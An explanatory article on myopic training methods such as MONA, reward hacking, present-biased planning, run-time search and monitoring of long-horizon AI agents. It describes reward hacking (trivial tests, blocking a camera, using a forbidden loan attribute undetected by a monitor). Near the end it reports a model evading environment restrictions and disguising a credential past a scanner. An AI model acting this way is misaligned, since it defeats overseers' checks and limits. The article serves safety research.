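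With Wu and colleagues' settings, scoring one reply requires up to 12 more messages, half from the simulated user and half from the model. Real users would make the method far more expensive. In their study, a conversation took 28 minutes on average, and each participant received $10.

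## Can short-sighted training be safer than far-sighted training?

Training a system with a short horizon can protect against errors in the reward, just as planning with a short horizon can protect against errors in the system's predictions. Rewards for open-ended tasks rarely match exactly what the designer wants, and a system that learns from long sequences of rewards has more ways to exploit the difference.

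Suppose the running example has a third action, C, which earns nothing now but interferes with whatever measures the reward. One step later, the system receives a measured reward of 10 for work that is worth nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary training values C at 9, B at 2.7 and A at 1, so the system learns to take C. With a discount factor of 0, training values A at 1 and the other two at 0, so it learns to take A. The shorter horizon removes the incentive to interfere, along with the incentive to do useful work that is rewarded later.

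Farquhar and colleagues call behavior like C multi-step reward hacking. The system earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear.

Multi-step hacks can be harder to catch because early steps can corrupt the evaluation of later ones. A long sequence can also take the system into situations that people don't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange strategy that wins is a good one. When the reward may be wrong, the overseer may not be able to tell whether a strange strategy with a high reward is brilliant or is exploiting an error. Developers usually change the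 reward after they notice a hack, but this doesn't help with hacks they never notice.

### One step at a time, with approval

Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, is short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In each state s, training favors the action a with the highest value of

r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

Here r_now is the action's immediate reward, and r_approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the system's prospects. The action gets no credit for rewards that arrive later.

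In the running example, an overseer who expects B to lead to a reward of 3 gives it an approval of 2.7, and gives C an approval of 0 because they see no use for it. B now scores 2.7, A scores 1 and C scores 0, so the system learns to take B. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognize C as tampering, as long as they see no good reason for it.

Approval replaces γV, the estimate of later rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary training adjusts V to match the rewards the system later receives, so V would come to reflect the reward of 10 that follows C. Approval is based on a forecast and never uses the observed result.

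Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would earn. They also prove that if approval equals the future reward that an expert would earn, MONA's policy earns at least as much as the expert's from every state. This is because the system chooses, at each step, the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, which is at least as good as copying the expert. A system trained with MONA can therefore outperform the people who supervise it.

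Both theorems measure performance by the reward the system receives, including any reward from hacks. If C brings in 10, the best policy by this measure takes C, and perfectly accurate approval would teach the system to take it too. MONA is safer only if the overseer doesn't foresee the measured reward from C, or foresees it but disapproves of how the system would get it.

### What the system has an incentive to control

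A causal influence diagram represents actions, states and rewards as points, with an arrow wherever one affects another. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is optimizing.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later one. Each of these states affects a reward that counts toward the action's credit. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, including whatever measures them.

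MONA trains an agent on only the immediate reward and the current approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to control these and the state its action immediately produces, but nothing later, because later states cannot affect the current approval.

Even when the theorem holds, the agent can gain by misleading the overseer about the current action, for example by making a bad plan sound sensible. The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates, and a trained system might do something that training never encouraged. If a language model already has a character that favors some hack, MONA may not remove it.

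### Tests that are too easy

The first of three experiments used a two-step task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a description of a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. It then wrote code to pass its own tests. A second language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The code's score depended on how many tests it passed, with a small penalty for length.

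The model could therefore cheat by writing correct tests that were too easy. The test score counted only a tenth as much as the code score. Suppose easy tests lower the test score by 0.2 but raise the share of tests that the code passes from 60% to 100%. Under ordinary training, writing easy tests lowers the total reward by 0.02 and raises it by 0.4. Under MONA, the first step gets no credit for the gain, which comes at the second step, so writing easy tests only lowers the first step's reward.

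Farquhar and colleagues trained the model with both ordinary training and MONA, ten times each, using the same rewards. They told it to act as a bad programmer at the start to leave room for improvement, because it already wrote good code. After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions made fewer obvious mistakes, but the tests they wrote had begun to differ. For a problem about capitalizing letters in each word of a text, the ordinary version tested single words and an empty text, while the MONA version also tested whole sentences.

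After about 500 training steps, the ordinary version often repeated one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA version wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinary version earned a higher measured reward, but the MONA version did better on tests the researchers had kept back. Both versions tried easy tests, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

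Rewarding each step separately is not enough to prevent this kind of hack. Both versions received separate scores for their tests and their code, but ordinary training let the code score influence the test-writing step.

On an AI safety research podcast, the host, Filan, asked David Lindner, who worked on MONA, why the MONA version didn't write trivial tests anyway, since they were correct and easy to write. Lindner thought the scoring model probably scored more thorough tests slightly higher, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought this reasonably imitated a person who finds ten identical tests odd without knowing what is wrong with them. But the researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the experiment doesn't show how MONA would behave if the overseer scored good and bad first steps equally.

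### Loan decisions and a monitor

The second experiment also had two steps. The model summarized an invented loan application, then used only the summary to decide whether to accept the application. The designers did not want a particular attribute of the applicant to affect the decision, so a monitor read the summaries and penalized any reference to that attribute.

Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that this attribute always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A match scored 1 point and a mismatch −1, so a model using only finances could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A model that consistently scored higher had to be using the forbidden attribute.

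Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than is possible without the forbidden attribute, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. When the researchers changed only that attribute in an application, the model's decisions changed. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without the attribute, and its decisions changed little when the attribute was changed.

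The result shows that a system can use information it should ignore even when a monitor finds no problem. It is weaker evidence that the monitor's penalty taught the model to hide anything, because the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty in one run, rewarding the model for mentioning the attribute, and got much the same results. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention such attributes before this training.

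### Blocking the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, allows longer sequences. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box, loses 0.01 for each step and has at most 50 steps. It can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

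If the intended solution takes 6 steps and the cheat takes 15, the intended solution earns 0.94 and the cheat earns 1.85. An agent that optimizes the whole episode will learn to cheat if it finds the cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues computed a policy that pushed in only one box, then used that policy's expected future reward as the approval reward. Because that policy would stop after one box, blocking the camera wouldn't increase its expected reward, so the agent received no extra approval for blocking it.

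They also varied how far ahead the agent looked. In the M-step version of MONA, an action's credit is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴹ⁻¹r_(M−1) + approval

where the approval covers what happens after those M steps. (This numbering makes M = 1 the basic version.) A discount factor reduces the influence of later rewards gradually, while this formula counts nearby rewards heavily and ignores direct rewards beyond the limit. If M covers the whole episode, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

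With accurate approval and M = 1, the agent pushed in one box as intended. As M increased, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this cheat led to reward in fewer steps. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a larger M to solve the task at all. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without cheating at some values of M. Lindner recalled a workable range of roughly 5 to 15 steps when he spoke to Filan.

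The workable range also depended on how hard it was to cheat. In a variant where the agent needed several boxes to block the camera, it could look further ahead without cheating. A designer usually won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so this result doesn't give a rule for choosing M.

A larger M does not always move the agent closer to the best full plan. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the upper path pays 1, −10 and 100, and the lower path pays −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead prefers the upper path by 1 to −1. With two steps it prefers the lower path by 9 to −9, and with three it prefers the upper path again by 91 to −91. A short-sighted agent can likewise start a longer hack whose first step happens to look good, so they could not prove that a short horizon rules out every hack that takes longer than the horizon.

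The researchers also tested whether MONA worked only by keeping the agent from discovering the cheat. They took a neural network that always cheated and continued training it with MONA. The network unlearned the cheat and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as a network starting from scratch. MONA therefore changed which behavior training reinforced, at least in this small grid.

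A fourth experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce a lasting hack for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of cooperating but ended up bidding up to their limits under both methods.

### Where approval comes from

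The three successful experiments depended on approval that did not use the results of the agent's actions. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. **The overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself.** It approves an action only if the action would help it do so. C gets no approval unless the overseer would have a use for it. This is very safe, but it limits the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out.
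2. **The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues.** The overseer doesn't see what the agent does next. It can approve a plan that it recognizes as good but could not have invented or carried out. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
3. **The overseer asks a better predictor.** This could be a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Traders might realize that C will lead to a measured reward of 10 and bet accordingly. The overseer would then approve of C without knowing why it pays.
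4. **The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and uses the reward it gets.** This prevents hacks that the overseer would never complete. But the agent can learn to set up a hack that the overseer completes without noticing.
5. **The agent finishes the task in a simulator.** With a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary training. With an imperfect one, the agent at least has no incentive to exploit features of the world that the simulator leaves out.
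6. **The overseer waits for the real rewards and calculates approval from them.** This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name.

The researchers tried a version of the fourth method in the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a copy of the model that training could not change. The copy made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. Training still optimized only one step, but the decisions again came to depend on the forbidden attribute.

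The model could still learn which summaries led the frozen copy to make the rewarded decision, even though the copy could not learn to cooperate with it. The causal diagram now had a path from the summary through the copy's decision to the approval, which gave the model an incentive to control that decision. The incentive theorem rules out this incentive only when no such path exists.

Since a summary could influence a frozen copy, ordinary training in the original loan experiment might also have taught a single-step trick. To check, the researchers compared the model's decisions on its own summaries with a frozen model's decisions on the same summaries. Early in ordinary training, the hack worked nearly as well with the frozen model, so it needed little coordination between the two steps. Later, the model did better than the frozen model, which suggests that the two steps had come to depend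 on each other.

### An overseer that has to learn

In Camera Dropbox, approval came from a policy computed with the correct reward, but a designer of a real system wouldn't have that reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this policy with an overseer that learned from examples. One simple model estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behavior, and another the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

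The table compares the best learned overseer with results from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released:

| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with approval from the computed policy | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows summarize existing data, so they do not independently replicate the long training runs. The third row comes from one author's small pilot runs, most of which used a single random seed. The agent in these pilot runs trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

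With the learned overseer, the agent apparently failed at the task in most episodes. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to block a camera first, so the absence of hacking may only reflect too little training. Heath acknowledges this and suggests that longer training could either improve performance or bring back the hacking.

The overseer also learned from examples of hacks, which makes this an easier test in one respect. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for cases where the overseer can't recognize a hack. A test closer to those cases would train the overseer without labeled hacks and let the agent train long enough to solve the task.

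### Can approval bring the long-term incentive back?

Years before these experiments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo challenged the reasoning behind such methods in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). He argued that an overseer has to consider an action's long-term effects to give useful approval. A system can then do best by predicting those effects too, so training on one step at a time need not produce short-sighted thinking. Ngo also doubted that such training would prevent manipulation, because an overseer who imagines the future can approve of one that only looks good.

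Filan retells one of Ngo's examples, in which an AI system has to write a book. After reading the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue. The finished book would contain propaganda in favor of AI, but the overseer either misses this or finds the propaganda convincing, and so expects the book to be good. The first paragraph earns approval because it leads toward the propaganda. Training rewards the system only for that paragraph, but the overseer's approval depends on the imagined book, so the system again has a long-term incentive.

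Lindner accepted that a policy like this could be optimal under MONA but argued that training was much less likely to produce it. Training changes a system gradually, so each early step toward a hack has to receive more approval than the alternatives. A plan to corrupt the overseer usually begins with steps that look odd or useless for the task.

Filan answered with a deliberately unrealistic story about gradual steps. In it, an AI system that makes chemicals happens to produce one that leaves the overseer slightly woozy. The overseer imagines taking it, predicts a favorable reaction and approves. Training then favors stronger versions. Lindner had no argument against the story as told, but replied that the future reward had leaked into the approval, which the people designing the approval have to prevent.

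Their discussion narrowed the disagreement to how much the overseer foresees. An overseer won't approve of C if they can't foresee its high measured reward, or if they foresee both the reward and the tampering. The danger arises when the overseer foresees the reward but not how the agent will get it. Lindner thought this combination was uncommon for a person who imagines how a plan would unfold, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

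Filan suggested that it could also arise when the agent hands part of its task to a company or another program that is good at reaching targets. The overseer can reasonably predict that the target will be met without knowing what the company or program will do to meet it. A rule against such delegation would be hard to enforce, because many ordinary actions, such as asking a friend for help, involve some delegation.

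Ngo's argument shows that short-sighted training does not guarantee safety, but the experiments show that it can prevent hacks that ordinary training produces from the same rewards. They don't show how often approval would leak in more realistic tasks, where a capable system might find many small ways to impress its overseer.

### Hidden incentives in short-sighted learners

A different problem can arise even without far-sighted approval. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that change the situations they will later face, as a recommendation system may do by changing what its users like. A learner that optimizes only its immediate reward should have no incentive to cause such changes, but some part of the training process may reward them anyway.

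Suppose an action lowers the current reward by 1 and raises the next step's reward by 3. A learner that considers only the immediate reward should avoid it. But suppose the developer trains several learners at once and, every ten steps, copies the ones with the highest total rewards. A learner that takes the action at every step loses 10 and gains 27 over those ten steps, since the gain from the last action comes too late to count. It finishes 17 ahead of a learner that never takes the action, so the developer is more likely to copy it.

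Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested for this effect with small tasks in which a truly short-sighted learner would ignore the later benefit. Learners that went through this kind of selection sometimes failed the test, as did some that used Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action.

Their remedy was to keep moving the learners between copies of the environment. When a learner improves its situation, the improvement then goes to another learner, so the first gains no advantage from its earlier actions. In their tests, learners that failed without this remedy passed with it.

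MONA's incentive theorem covers the credit that training gives to each action, but not choices that developers make outside training. If a developer trains twenty models with MONA and keeps the one with the highest total reward, the selection favors any model that happened to learn a multi-step hack. To avoid this, the developer could select models by their approval scores or by separate tests that the models can't influence.

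### Foresight or hindsight?

MONA conflicts with the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues tested, in which raters saw a simulated outcome before judging a shopping assistant. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hindsight encourages multi-step hacks, citing the frozen-copy experiment as an example. They would rely on foresight and address single-step problems such as flattery in other ways, such as giving the overseer better tools for judging each action.

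Each method corrects a mistake that the other can make. Suppose action D seems to bring a reward of 3 one step later but actually brings −1. An overseer using foresight gives D 2.7, while an overseer using hindsight sees the bad result and gives D −0.9. Hindsight fails with action C, because the overseer sees a measured reward of 10 and gives the action 9.

The better choice therefore depends on whether the agent can corrupt the evidence about the outcome. In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, the assistant couldn't, so hindsight was a good check on its claims. An agent that writes its own tests or controls the records of its work can change what the overseer sees, which makes hindsight riskier.

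A designer might try to combine the two by using outcomes to improve the overseer's forecasts without rewarding the actions that led to those outcomes. But if the agent has corrupted some of the outcomes, the overseer may learn to expect high rewards from actions like C. To avoid this, the designer would need outcomes that the agent couldn't have influenced.

### When is the protection worth its cost?

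MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. This required no planning across steps because the tests were already available at the second step. The penalty for long code discouraged this hack.

The size of a step therefore matters. An agent can carry out an elaborate hack within a step that lasts a whole day, but an overseer can't say much about the usefulness of a step that is a single word. Lindner told Filan that designers should choose the largest step in which the system couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. He also pointed out that developers who train chatbots on human ratings usually optimize one response at a time, which is already a kind of MONA. MONA would differ more from ordinary training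 for an agent that works for a day, which might receive approval for its approach after each hour.

The overseer's judgment also limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would probably not have discovered AlphaGo's famous move, because people did not foresee its value. Filan was less sure, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to measure how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea. He expects such systems to surpass their overseers because people can often recognize a good research proposal they would not have thought of themselves.

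Collecting approval also takes labor. MONA saves some computing because training doesn't carry rewards back through a long sequence, and Lindner said it sometimes helped agents find good first steps sooner. But he agreed that this labor would probably cost more than the computing MONA saved.

Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. They did not recommend it for the systems of that time because they thought the systems were too weak, and the stakes of their uses too low, to justify a possible loss of performance. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first. Lindner was somewhat more positive in the interview. He said MONA could plausibly improve performance in the near term, because it had produced better code in the team's experiments by the measure that mattered.

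The advice depended on conditions that can change. Farquhar and colleagues expected MONA to become necessary, though not sufficient, once developers could no longer count on detecting and correcting important hacks, especially if systems seemed able to copy themselves. They also made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.

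## What can restrain a short-sighted component once the system is in use?

Reward shaping, hindsight feedback and MONA all work during training. People who deploy a system often can't retrain it, but they can still limit its actions, check them or change how it chooses among them. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing options beforehand | Actions that someone has ruled out | Harmful actions that nobody thought to rule out | Lost usefulness when a forbidden action would have been right |
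| Review before irreversible steps | Permanent mistakes that the reviewer recognizes | Early mistakes that look harmless | Waiting, and the reviewer's time |
| Searching ahead at run time | Choices that look good now but turn out badly within the range of the search | Consequences beyond that range, or ones that get the wrong score | Computing and slower decisions |
| Judging sequences of actions | Harm that builds up over several acceptable steps | Harm from a single step before the monitor reacts | Computing and false alarms |

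### Removing options beforehand

A permission system fixes in advance which files, accounts and tools an agent can use. An action filter checks each action the agent proposes and blocks any that break a rule. A shield also uses a model of the environment to block actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a filter might stop a robot from driving into a wall, while a shield would stop it from going too fast to brake in time.

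Permissions take very little computation and work even on a component with γ1 = 0, which no delayed penalty can deter. Shields need more computation and an accurate model of the environment. None of these measures makes the component more far-sighted. If someone blocks A, the component in the running example takes B only because B is the best option left. If another quick reward remains unblocked, it may take that instead.

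Blocking an action also causes a loss when the action would have been right. Suppose B is available only some of the time. The overseer gains 1.7 from blocking A when B is available, but loses 1 when A is the only reward on offer. A permanent block is therefore worthwhile only if B is available more than about 37% of the time. A filter that detects whether B is available would avoid this loss, but it needs more information than a simple permission does.

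### When a deadline helps an agent finish

In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) show how removing options can help an agent complete a long task. They represent the task as a graph whose points are states of progress and whose arrows are steps, each with a cost. The agent has present bias, meaning that it counts the cost of its next step in full but multiplies all later costs, and the reward for finishing, by a factor β less than 1. It doesn't realize that it will have the same bias later. It replans after each step and quits if the remaining cost seems larger than the reward.

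By contrast, the component with γ1 = 0.2 discounts by the same factor at every step, so it doesn't abandon its plans. But a compromise between that component and a patient overseer can reverse itself in much the same way.

Kleinberg and Oren's example is a student who has to complete two projects during a three-week course. A week costs her 1 unit of effort if she does no projects, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Finishing the course is worth 16, and β = 1/2, so the reward always seems worth 8 to her. The table shows her best plans as they look to her each week if she has done no projects so far:

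| Week | Plan | Apparent cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing now, then one project in each later week | 1 + ½(4 + 4) = 5 |
| 1 | One project now, one next week | 4 + ½(4 + 1) = 6.5 |
| 2 | Nothing now, both projects in week 3 | 1 + ½(9) = 5.5 |
| 2 | One project now, one in week 3 | 4 + ½(4) = 6 |
| 3 | Both projects now | 9 |

She does nothing in week 1 and puts the work off again in week 2. In week 3, the remaining effort of 9 seems larger than the reward, so she drops the course.

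Now suppose the instructor requires one project by the end of week 2. This removes only the point in the graph where she begins week 3 with nothing done. She therefore does one project in week 2, and because the other costs only 4 in week 3, she finishes. Her true cost is 9, well below the reward of 16. A developer could set a similar deadline for a software agent by requiring the first part of a program to pass its tests by a certain point.

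Removing options can also make an agent fail. Kleinberg and Oren describe a graph where the agent needs a route that it will never complete. Suppose the reward is 20, β is still 1/2, and the first step costs 4. The agent can then take an upper route with steps costing 10 and 1, or a lower route with steps costing 5 and 8.

At the start, the upper route seems to cost 4 + ½(11) = 9.5, less than the apparent reward of 10, so the agent begins. After the first step, the upper route seems to cost 10.5 and the lower one 9, so the agent switches to the lower route and finishes. If we remove the upper route, the whole task seems to cost 10.5 at the start, and the agent never begins. If we remove the lower route, the agent begins but then quits.

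### If the agent foresees its own bias

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies an agent that knows it will be biased later. The agent still weighs present costs more heavily than later ones, but it predicts its own future choices by working backward from the end of the task.

If the student plans this way, she knows that she would quit if she reached week 3 with no projects done, so she does one project in week 2 and one in week 3. She finishes at the same true cost of 9 with or without the deadline.

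Foreseeing the bias greatly reduces the worst possible cost. Suppose β = 1/2 and finishing a task costs 1 now but 50% more after each step of delay. Waiting is free, and the agent can wait up to 10 times. Finishing at the next step always seems to cost ½ × 1.5 = 0.75 times as much as finishing now, so an agent unaware of its bias waits until the end, when finishing costs about 58. An agent that foresees its bias finishes immediately, at a cost of 1. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that such an agent's cost is never more than 1/β times the lowest possible cost, or twice the lowest in this example, while an unaware agent's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

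But foresight doesn't always help. In the example with two routes, the agent would know at the start that it was going to take the lower one, so the task would seem to require too much effort. The agent would never begin, and removing either route wouldn't change that.

Foresight can be even more harmful when the agent is collecting rewards. Suppose an agent with the same bias can take a reward of 1 now or wait while it grows to 1.9, 3.6, 6.9 and finally 13. An unaware agent waits until the reward is 6.9 and takes it, because 13 one step later seems worth only 6.5. An agent that foresees this also knows that it would take 3.6 rather than wait for 6.9, and 1.9 rather than wait for 3.6, so it takes 1 immediately.

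Removing one option solves this problem. If the agent can't take the 6.9, it knows it would go on to collect 13, so it waits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that removing a small share of the options can greatly improve the worst case for such agents.

These are mathematical results about idealized agents. To apply them, a designer has to know how much effort each step takes and whether the agent anticipates its later choices. For a language-model agent, the simplest approach may be to run the same task with and without an intermediate deadline and compare how often the agent finishes.

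### Review before irreversible steps

Another measure lets the agent work freely but holds any action that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file, until a reviewer approves it. The agent keeps most of its usefulness, and the reviewer can concentrate on the actions where a mistake would be permanent.

The program that carries out the action should enforce a pause for review, because a short-sighted component may have little incentive to request one.

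Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in an hour, 10 of them irreversible, and each review takes 6 minutes. Reviewing only the irreversible actions adds an hour, while reviewing all 200 would add 20 hours. Designers can reduce the delay by making more actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for a month or saving emails as drafts, though this requires some storage.

Review works poorly when a mistake becomes permanent before anyone recognizes it. If the student begins week 3 with nothing done, she will quit, even though no single step she took looked irreversible. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only the final payment in a badly planned purchase may find nothing wrong with that payment.

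### Do language models act on their own lookahead?

Language models that reason in writing often discuss what might happen several steps later. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether these discussions affect the models' choices. They had models play four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4 × 9 board and try to get four in a line.

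Researchers analyzed 9,696 written reasoning records from 14 models whose full reasoning was visible. Another model, GPT-5, turned the moves and replies mentioned in each record into a tree. On average, the models looked about 1.8 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Earlier research had inferred that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead in the same game. Models that considered more first moves tended to win more often, but looking deeper did not predict more wins once the researchers accounted for the number of first moves considered.

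Chen and colleagues then compared formulas for predicting the models' choices. The short-sighted formula scored the board right after each possible move. Another formula scored the last positions in the tree and worked backward, assuming each player would choose the best move for themselves. The short-sighted formula predicted better for every model they tested this way. On turns where only one of the two formulas was right, the short-sighted one was right 1,236 times and the other 512 times. An experiment that removed selected paragraphs from the reasoning also suggested that the models relied mainly on the nearest moves.

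This doesn't show that the models gave later rewards a low weight. Even the short-sighted formula counted patterns such as three pieces in a row, which are valuable because of what may follow. A model might also have good reason to ignore its deeper analysis if that analysis left out the opponent's best reply. The result resembles the knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues could not analyze proprietary models because their developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning.

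### Does explicit search correct greedy choices?

A developer can build lookahead into the system instead of relying on the model's written reasoning. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested this on questions that an agent answers by following links through a database of facts. They made sure that the available links always included a path to the answer. Their planner, FLARE, does the following before each action:

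1. A language model proposes up to eight possible actions.
2. The planner simulates 16 possible futures, each up to three steps long.
3. A language model scores each future as a whole, and the planner uses these scores to estimate the value of each first action.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest value, and the planner starts again from the new state.

They compared FLARE with three simpler methods. The greedy method took the action with the best immediate score. Beam search kept the eight partial paths with the highest scores so far, and simple lookahead simulated two steps. The accuracy figures are averages over four language models and two agent designs:

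| Method | Accuracy on CWQ | Accuracy on WebQSP | Accuracy on GrailQA | Fell for a trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

A trap was an action that scored well immediately but made the answer much harder or impossible to reach. Beam search chose traps more often than the greedy method did, so considering more paths was not enough when the scores did not account for later consequences. The methods all performed equally well when the researchers forced them to start with a correct action, and all failed when forced to start with a trap. A review of irreversible steps would probably have missed these mistakes, because following a link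 looks harmless.

FLARE also helped with the household tasks in ALFWorld. An agent using GPT-4o-mini succeeded 61.3% of the time with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 66.7% with beam search and 77.8% with FLARE. An agent trained with reinforcement learning succeeded 77.4% of the time, so FLARE's search at run time worked about as well as training.

The search needed far more computation. With FLARE's settings, each real action could require 48 simulated steps and 16 judgments of whole futures. In tests with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the database questions, FLARE used about 21,000 tokens on average and raised average accuracy from about 64% to 75%. Without the limit on proposed actions, it needed about 61,000 tokens for similar accuracy. Search could also make up for a smaller model, as the Llama model with FLARE beat greedy GPT-4o in five of six comparisons.

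The experiment shows that greedy choice works badly on these tasks, but it doesn't show that language models always choose greedily, because Wang and colleagues programmed the greedy method to ignore later results. The models they used were also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may plan better without help.

Explicit search can still be short-sighted. Wang and colleagues prove that for any search depth k, there are tasks of H steps in which the search misses at least

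⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

rewards of the largest possible size, where the brackets mean rounding down. They construct these tasks by placing each reward one step beyond the range of the search. With 100 steps and a search three steps deep, the agent can miss 24 such rewards. Doubling the depth to six reduces this to 14, but it can also greatly increase the number of futures to consider.

The search also has to score future outcomes correctly. If it uses the component's discount factor of 0.2, it will still rank A above B. If it uses the overseer's factor but scores outcomes by the measured reward, it may find action C, which tampers with the measurement and gets a reward of 10. A search that corrects short-sightedness can therefore bring back the multi-step reward hacking that short-sighted training prevents.

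An agent given a search tool may not use it well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that process images and text try actions in a simulator before taking them. In the games and the navigation and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so bad predictions couldn't explain poor results there.

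Without the simulator, GPT-4o succeeded at 40% of these tasks on average and GPT-5 at 47%, so both had room to improve. But most models did worse when they could use it, except for the GPT-5 family. Across all the experiments, which also included questions about images, some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases. Qian and colleagues found that the models struggled to decide when to simulate, interpret the results and act on them. FLARE searches before every action, so the model doesn't have to decide when to simulate.

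### Judging the whole sequence

A filter that judges each of the student's weeks separately is unlikely to flag any of them, since a week without a project is reasonable by itself. A monitor that looks at the whole sequence could detect that the deadline is getting closer and she hasn't started. It would have to step in before the end of week 2, because by week 3 she prefers to quit.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring in practice. In the July post, the company reports problems with an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on said to submit them through GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the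 restrictions on its environment, then posted to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, and the model disguised the credential to get it through.

In these incidents, the model kept working toward a later result despite repeated obstacles, while earlier models had given up, so the incidents do not show a short-sighted component. The problem was that the model ignored limits on how it could reach its goal. The incidents are still relevant because they show how a series of actions can have a result nobody would approve, even when each action looks acceptable.

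OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence as it develops. If the model seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company then recreated a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

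This is encouraging but limited evidence. The model did not necessarily attempt the same actions in the recreated situations. OpenAI had also trained it to remember instructions better over long tasks, so the monitor may not be the only reason for its later behavior. The company restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. It had made the first version deliberately cautious and was still adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It did not publish the monitor's false alarm rate or computing use.

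The computation needed for monitoring can grow quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, each adding 500 tokens to the record. A monitor that reads each action once processes 500,000 tokens. If it rereads the whole record after every action, it processes about 250 million. Rereading after every 50 actions reduces the total to about 5 million, but the agent can then take up to 50 actions before the monitor can detect a problem.
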